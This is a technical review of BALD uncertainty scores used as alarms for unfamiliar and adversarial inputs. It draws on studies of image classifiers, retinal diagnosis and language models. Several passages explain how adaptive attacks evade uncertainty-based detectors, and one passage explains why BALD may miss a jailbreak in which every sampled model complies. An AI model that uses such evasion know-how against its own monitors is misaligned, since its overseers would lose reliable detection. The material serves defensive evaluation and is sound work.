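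The rule rejected most attacks on the spam classifier, except those from a method by Carlini and Wagner that searches for very small changes. Results were mixed for the classifier that distinguishes 1s from 9s, and poor for the 3s-versus-8s and malware classifiers. None of these attacks had to keep the variance low. Grosse and colleagues note that they did not tune the rule and that an attacker who adapts to it would be a harder test.

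In *The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, Grosse, Smith and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest change to an input that made a Gaussian process more than 95% confident in the wrong class without making it more uncertain than it was on the original input. They used spam data and pairs of classes from MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and optimised each classifier on only 750 examples.

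The attack fooled the Gaussian process every time, although its confidence was often just below the target, at about 0.948. The attack needed little or no extra change to the inputs to avoid raising the uncertainty. For 1s against 9s, the average size of the change was 0.053 with and without this condition. For 3s against 8s it rose only from 0.029 to 0.030, and for spam from 0.006 to 0.008. If moving away from the training data always raised uncertainty, meeting the condition should have required much larger changes.

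For a fixed variance of the class probability, BALD rises as the mean prediction becomes more confident. A variance of 0.001 gives a score of about 0.002 when the mean probability is 0.7 and 0.011 when it is 0.95. An image could therefore pass a variance test and still have a higher BALD score than the original. But a mean probability of 0.95 also caps the score at 0.199, which limits BALD's ability to detect the attack when a variance test misses it.

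### Attacks prepared on another model

An attacker may not have access to the detector's model. Grosse and colleagues tested this case by giving a Bayesian neural network the images they had made to attack the Gaussian process. The network often misclassified them with high confidence and low variance. Variance was more useful on ordinary inputs and on images made by attacking a conventional network, where it was generally low when the Bayesian network was right and high when it was wrong.

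When uncertainty does detect attacks on a conventional network, it may be because those attacks did not have to work against several plausible models at once. An attacker who accounts for uncertainty can apparently remove that weakness by using a substitute model. These tests used small images and only two classes per task, so the result may not extend to classifying photographs into many classes.

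Schweighofer and colleagues also attacked a single model when they compared uncertainty measures on adversarial images. They used one-step and iterative attacks and estimated uncertainty with an ensemble of ten networks. They used the test to study how the measures behave, and say explicitly that they do not claim any measure resists attack.

Disagreement scores detect an attack more easily when it targets only one network. In the earlier example of a five-network ensemble, BALD was high when an attack fooled only one member, although this did not change the ensemble's answer. BALD was zero when the attack fooled all five members, the case where detection matters most because the ensemble's answer was wrong.

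### Tramèr's reduction

A 2022 result by Florian Tramèr, which Feng and colleagues cite, gives a more general reason to doubt any claim of reliable detection. Tramèr showed that a robust detector could be turned into a robust classifier.

Suppose a classifier and its detector are guaranteed to accept every ordinary image and classify it correctly, and to either give the right answer or raise the alarm on any image within a distance d of an ordinary one. They can then be used to build a classifier that answers correctly despite any change of up to d/2. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches all the images within d/2 of it until the detector accepts one, and returns the label of that image. The search must succeed because the original image is among them. The accepted image is within d of the original, so the guarantee implies that its label is right.

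The search would take far too long on real images to be a practical way to build a classifier, but it shows that strong claims about detection imply strong claims about classification. Feng and colleagues therefore argue that the two kinds of claim deserve equal scrutiny. They write that, after nearly a decade of research, the only methods whose measured robustness had held up at the usual limits used adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from attacked images as well as ordinary ones. A BALD detector that caught every attack within those limits without adversarial training would imply an advance that researchers had long failed to make directly.

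The reduction does not rule out a weaker detector. Even if the AUROC of 0.728 against one fixed attack had been correct, the detector could still fail against other attacks, so the reduction would not turn it into a robust classifier. BALD could also catch many adversarial images that were not designed to evade it.

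## Using the score as an alarm

To use the BALD score as an alarm, a developer chooses a threshold and decides what the system should do when an input scores above it. The system might withhold its answer, pass the input to a person or switch to a more cautious procedure. Gillis and Trappenberg note that detecting OOD inputs and withholding doubtful answers both work by comparing an uncertainty score with a threshold.

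### Setting the threshold

Developers usually start by choosing a false-alarm rate, the share of ordinary inputs they are willing to flag. For a rate of 5%, they score ordinary inputs that the model did not train on and set the threshold at the 95th percentile of those scores. Using training inputs would make the threshold too low, because sampled models tend to agree more on examples they have already learned. The procedure needs no unfamiliar inputs, but it also doesn't measure how many of them the alarm will catch.

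Setting a threshold for a low false-alarm rate requires many ordinary inputs. With 1,000 of them and a target rate of 5%, about 50 score above the threshold, and the actual false-alarm rate is usually between 3.6% and 6.4%. With a target rate of 0.1%, only one scores above it, so a single odd image can shift the threshold a lot.

A threshold can also be based on the quality users need. *Application of simultaneous uncertainty quantification for image segmentation with probabilistic deep learning* studies models that outline throat tumours on scans. It uses validation scans to find the certainty at which a model's predicted overlap with the reference outline is 0.61, and sets the threshold there because human observers' outlines overlap with each other by the same amount.

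### How many alarms are right

Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are unfamiliar, and its threshold flags 5% of ordinary inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones. It raises 49,950 false alarms and 400 correct ones, so only 0.8% of its 50,350 alarms are correct. The table shows results for the same detector when only the number of unfamiliar inputs changes.

| Unfamiliar inputs per million | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
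|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 400 | 49,950 | 0.8% |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 49,500 | 7.5% |
| 100,000 | 40,000 | 45,000 | 47% |
| 500,000 | 200,000 | 25,000 | 89% |

When a detector flags 40% of unfamiliar inputs and 5% of ordinary ones, the odds that an alarm is right are 8 times the odds that an input is unfamiliar. If one input in a thousand is unfamiliar, fewer than 1% of alarms are right. For half of them to be right, the detector would have to flag only 0.04% of ordinary inputs while still catching 40% of unfamiliar ones.

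The AUROC is the same in every row of the table. These detection rates would give an AUROC of about 0.84, roughly what BALD with dropout achieved on CIFAR-10, if the two sets of scores were normally distributed with equal width. A benchmark with equal numbers of ordinary and unfamiliar images matches the last row, where the detector looks most useful.

The alarm also misses 600 of the 1,000 unfamiliar inputs in the first row. These make up 0.06% of the inputs that pass, compared with 0.1% without the alarm, so the alarm requires about 50,000 reviews and reduces the system's exposure by less than half.

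A detector this weak can still reveal a change in the inputs as a whole. On 10,000 ordinary inputs a day, it raises about 500 alarms, and chance rarely changes that number by more than 44. If 2% of the inputs become unfamiliar, the expected number rises to 570. The developer could then look for a cause, such as a new camera, without relying on any single alarm. This works only if the inputs are largely independent and the score is stable from day to day.

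### Mistakes, unfamiliar inputs and attackers

The right score for guarding against ordinary mistakes is the model's own estimate of its expected loss. Hofman and colleagues prove this for selective prediction. They average the loss over growing shares of the inputs, so the first input answered counts in every average and the last in only one. The total is therefore lowest when inputs with a low expected loss come first. The score to use is one minus the highest averaged probability if the loss is the error rate, and total entropy if it is log loss. They confirmed the pattern with a random forest, an ensemble of decision trees, on data about forest cover, but caution that the result depends on the model's probabilities being accurate.

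Total entropy and one minus the largest averaged probability rank inputs in the same order when there are two classes, but their rankings can differ when there are more. Suppose the averaged probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4 at one input, and 0.65 for one class and 0.05 for each of seven others at a second input. The answer for the first input is more likely to be wrong, with a 40% chance of error against 35%. But the second input has almost twice the total entropy, 1.33 nats against 0.67, so a system using total entropy would withhold the second answer before the first.

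BALD can be much worse for selective prediction, where the system withholds the answers with the highest uncertainty scores. If every sampled model gives two classes a probability of 0.5, the answer is wrong half the time, but its BALD score is zero, so the system would withhold it last. Hofman and colleagues therefore question the common practice of judging disagreement measures by selective prediction.

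For detecting unfamiliar inputs, BALD has an advantage if many ordinary inputs are ambiguous, but total entropy usually does as well or better on clean collections. Schweighofer and colleagues tested 16 pairings of image collections, and a measure of disagreement performed best in only one. They suggest that low label noise may explain this. However, measures of disagreement did better than total entropy on moderately corrupted copies of familiar images.

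Neither score adequately protects against an attacker. Thorough attacks made altered images look more certain than ordinary ones, and an attacker can also try again after a failure. Even if an alarm caught 40% of attempts and the outcomes were independent, there would be a 99.99% chance that at least one of ten attempts would get through. Blocking a user after the first alarm would limit this, but the first attempt would still have a 60% chance of getting past the alarm. The attacker also controls the base rate, so a developer cannot estimate it from past traffic.

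### Withholding uncertain answers

A developer with an ensemble may deploy the averaged prediction, or deploy one network and use the others only to estimate uncertainty. Schweighofer and colleagues tested whether this choice changes which score works best. They trained ten networks on each of four image collections, then varied the share of test images the system answered, from the most certain half to all of them. The table gives the average accuracy over that range, in percent, for all four collections.

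Two of the scores use cross-entropy, −Σ p ln q, which is high when one network's prediction q gives low probability to the classes that another network's prediction p gives high probability to.

| Score used to withhold answers | One network answers | Average of ten networks answers |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 79.67 | 83.02 |
| Entropy of the one network | 87.50 | 89.20 |
| Total entropy | 88.12 | 90.23 |
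| BALD | 88.12 | 90.07 |
| Cross-entropy between the one network and each network | 88.24 | 89.46 |
| Cross-entropy averaged over all pairs of networks | 88.22 | 90.30 |

Schweighofer and colleagues conclude that the score should match the model that makes the prediction. For example, suppose nine of ten networks give class 1 a probability of 0.99 and the tenth gives it 0.01. Total entropy is 0.342 and BALD is 0.286, whichever network the developer has deployed. But the deployed network's average cross-entropy with the ten networks depends on which one it is. It is 4.11 for the tenth network, whose answer is probably wrong, and 0.51 for any of the other nine, whose answer is probably right.

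The measured benefit of matching the score to the predictor is smaller than this example might suggest. When one network makes the prediction, the matched score is only 0.02 points better than the pairwise score, which averages over all pairs. That difference is well within the variation between runs. The mismatch matters more when the average makes the prediction, because a score centred on one network is then 0.84 points worse than the pairwise score. A developer could therefore use the pairwise score in both cases and lose almost nothing.

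BALD and total entropy also perform almost equally well here. Both improve on random order by 7 to 8.5 points, and they differ by at most 0.16 points. BALD probably does well because most of these photographs are clear, so the networks tend to disagree on the ones they get wrong. BALD would miss more mistakes on a collection with many ambiguous images.

### Referring patients to doctors

Leibig, Allken and colleagues (2017), in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*, tested an alarm that refers uncertain cases to a doctor. Their networks examined retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy. The team trained them on 35,126 images and tested them on 53,576 others and on 1,200 from a separate collection, Messidor. For each image, they ran the network repeatedly with dropout and used the standard deviation of the predicted probability of disease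 as the uncertainty score.

The standard deviation is related to BALD but ranks images differently. One healthy eye that the network classified correctly had a mean probability of disease of 0.36 and a standard deviation of 0.14. An eye that it wrongly called diseased had a mean of 0.68 and a standard deviation of 0.27. The approximation Var(p) / (2p(1−p)) gives them BALD scores of about 0.04 and 0.17, so both scores rank the misclassified eye as more uncertain. But for a given standard deviation, BALD is higher when the prediction is more confident, so ranking by standard deviation tends to refer more borderline cases and fewer confident ones than BALD does.

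The networks' ability to distinguish diseased from healthy eyes improved steadily as the researchers removed the most uncertain images. The table gives the AUROC for diagnosis on the remaining images.

| Test images | Disease to detect | None referred | 10% referred | 20% referred | 30% referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main collection | Mild or worse | 0.889 | 0.898 | 0.908 | 0.918 |
| Main collection | Moderate or worse | 0.927 | 0.938 | 0.947 | 0.956 |
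| Messidor | Mild or worse | 0.936 | 0.948 | 0.956 | 0.968 |
| Messidor | Moderate or worse | 0.955 | 0.965 | 0.973 | 0.978 |

For mild disease on the main collection, referring 20% of the images to doctors raised accuracy on the rest from about 87% to at least 90%. Of every 100 images, the network would have misclassified about 13, and roughly 5 of those were among the 20 it referred. About a quarter of the alarms were therefore correct. That share is far higher than in the example with 1,000 unfamiliar inputs per million, largely because mistakes are much more common than one in a thousand. But the alarm missed about 8 of the 13 mistakes. The accuracy of the whole service would also depend on the doctors, who may find the same images difficult.

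Leibig and colleagues compared the score with the ordinary output of a network with dropout off and with the uncertainty of a Gaussian process, and neither alternative was competitive with the score. This is evidence that averaging over sampled models helps, but it does not show whether disagreement is better than total entropy. The benefit for ordinary diagnosis also did not carry over reliably to unfamiliar images. Leibig and colleagues report that the score's response to these images depended on the task, although they could make the response more robust.

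The tumour-outlining study comes closer to testing BALD, because it ranks scans for referral by BALD, total entropy and expected entropy, among other scores. It measures the quality of the remaining outlines as the share of scans referred rises to 90%.

### BALD in language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of one) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. To compute BALD, a developer runs the model several times on the same text with dropout on, subtracts expected entropy from total entropy at each position, and averages the results over the text.

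Sengupta, Seth and Chakraborty (2026), in *Distilling What Matters*, use this score in distillation, which trains a small student model to imitate a larger teacher. Many models come with dropout turned off, so the method turns it on to compute the score and then restores the original setting. Training skips an update when the teacher's BALD score is high and the student's is low, each compared with that model's own recent scores.

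Setting the threshold relative to a model's recent scores accounts for differences in BALD's scale between models. On 500 texts with three dropout runs each, BALD averaged 0.049 for one teacher, GPT2-XL, and 0.152 for another, OPT-2.7B. GPT2-XL's highest score was 0.107, so a fixed threshold of 0.11 would flag none of its texts but probably most of OPT-2.7B's. A deployed alarm should instead base its threshold on the model's scores for a fixed set of ordinary inputs. If the threshold followed recent scores, a large influx of unfamiliar inputs would soon raise it, and the alarm would go back to flagging its usual share of inputs.

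All 500 texts scored above zero. Sengupta and colleagues take this as evidence of a real signal, but random noise in the weights would also produce nonzero scores. In a more informative check, another language model rated the factual accuracy of the teacher's answers at 25.2 out of 100 when the rule skipped an update and 28.6 when it did not. The difference is in the expected direction but not statistically significant, and Sengupta and colleagues call it only suggestive.

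With three extra runs, one pass through the training data took 42% longer for instruction following and about 170% longer for code. When each sampled model is nearly certain of the next token, expected entropy is close to zero, so Sengupta and colleagues propose using the entropy of a single run instead. This would save the most computation where subtracting expected entropy changes the score least. In open-ended writing, many next words are reasonable, so total entropy can be high even when the models agree.

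Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, use BALD to estimate whether a language model has answered a mathematics question correctly. They have the model write its reasoning and answer with dropout off, then keep this text fixed, turn dropout on and measure disagreement only over the tokens of the final answer. The score can reveal uncertainty even when every run would produce the same answer.

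Keeping the reasoning fixed saves computation but can hide mistakes. If the reasoning ends with the error "12 + 7 = 18", every run is likely to copy 18 into the answer, and the BALD score will be near zero. Ma and colleagues point out more generally that an answer can be very probable given incorrect reasoning. In several of their tests, averaging the ordinary token probabilities over the whole text gave better-calibrated confidence than methods that need extra runs.

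They also tested ways to convert a confidence score into a probability of being right. One method, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never falls as confidence rises. It often needed only 50 answers marked right or wrong. But a curve could transfer from one dataset or model to another and still fail to transfer in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues also chose the dropout rate separately for each model, so a developer would have to choose the rate before setting a threshold.

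Dropout may be a poor choice even for a network trained with it. *BALD-SAM* (2026) uses BALD to choose the next prompt for a model that outlines objects in images. With a Laplace approximation, the overlap between the outlines and the objects was 0.081 higher than with random prompts. With part of the network retrained using dropout, the overlap was 0.086 lower than with random prompts, and also lower than when the researchers added dropout only after training. This experiment tested prompt selection, not detection, but it shows how much the sampling method can matter.

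A brief literature search found no study that tests BALD on unfamiliar or adversarial prompts. Some defences against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model produce output it was trained to refuse, use other kinds of uncertainty. *LightDefense* (2025) paraphrases the prompt, adds dummy tokens or changes the system message, and measures how the response varies while the weights stay fixed. BALD instead varies the weights and keeps the prompt fixed. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) uses changes in entropy across a model's layers to look for jailbreaks. Evidence for either method would not apply to BALD.

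The score may miss a successful jailbreak if every sampled model complies with the request, because there is then little disagreement to measure. Averaging over a long text can also hide a short burst of disagreement. If 5 tokens in 500 score 0.6 and the rest score 0.01, the average is 0.016, which is lower than the average for a harmless text that scores 0.02 throughout. Gillis and Trappenberg report that a language model's stated confidence, another possible warning signal, becomes less reliable on unfamiliar inputs and under adversarial prompting.

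### Checks for a working alarm

A developer who wants to use BALD to detect unfamiliar inputs should include ambiguous ordinary inputs in the test set, in the proportion expected in real use. Without them, the test cannot show whether BALD has any advantage over total entropy. The developer should also report the share of unfamiliar inputs caught at the chosen false-alarm rate, because two detectors with the same AUROC can catch very different shares at that rate.

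Recording total entropy alongside BALD takes almost no extra computation, because computing BALD already requires it. Together, the two scores can also guide the response. If total entropy is high and BALD is low, the sampled models make similarly uncertain predictions, which suggests that the input is ambiguous, and a clearer photograph may help. If both are high, the models' predictions differ, and a person should check whether the input belongs to any known class. If both are low, neither score raises an alarm, but the input may still be unfamiliar or altered.

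Retraining can make an old threshold useless without causing any visible error. Suppose that scores for ordinary and unfamiliar inputs each follow an exponential distribution, and that more training data halves every score. A threshold that flagged 5% of ordinary inputs and 40% of unfamiliar ones will then flag 0.25% and 16%. A team that watched only the number of alarms would think the system had improved greatly, although it now misses 84% of unfamiliar inputs instead of 60%. The ranking has not changed, so setting a new threshold from freshly scored ordinary inputs would restore the original rates. The threshold also needs to be recalibrated after changes to the dropout rate, the number of sampled models or the length of the texts.

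A security test should assume the attacker knows the score, the threshold and how the system samples its models. The attack should search for inputs that the model gets wrong and that score below the threshold, and the test should report the share of attempts that achieve both. If the alarm uses BALD, the attack must lower BALD itself, not just total entropy. The attack should also average over many sampled models, because the noise from sampling only a few can make a detector look harder to evade than it is.

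Attackers may also try to overload the reviewers. In the example with a million inputs, adding 50,000 inputs designed to trigger the alarm would double the number of reviews. A test should measure how easily an attacker can raise the score of a harmless input. The developer should also decide in advance what the system does when alarms arrive faster than people can check them.
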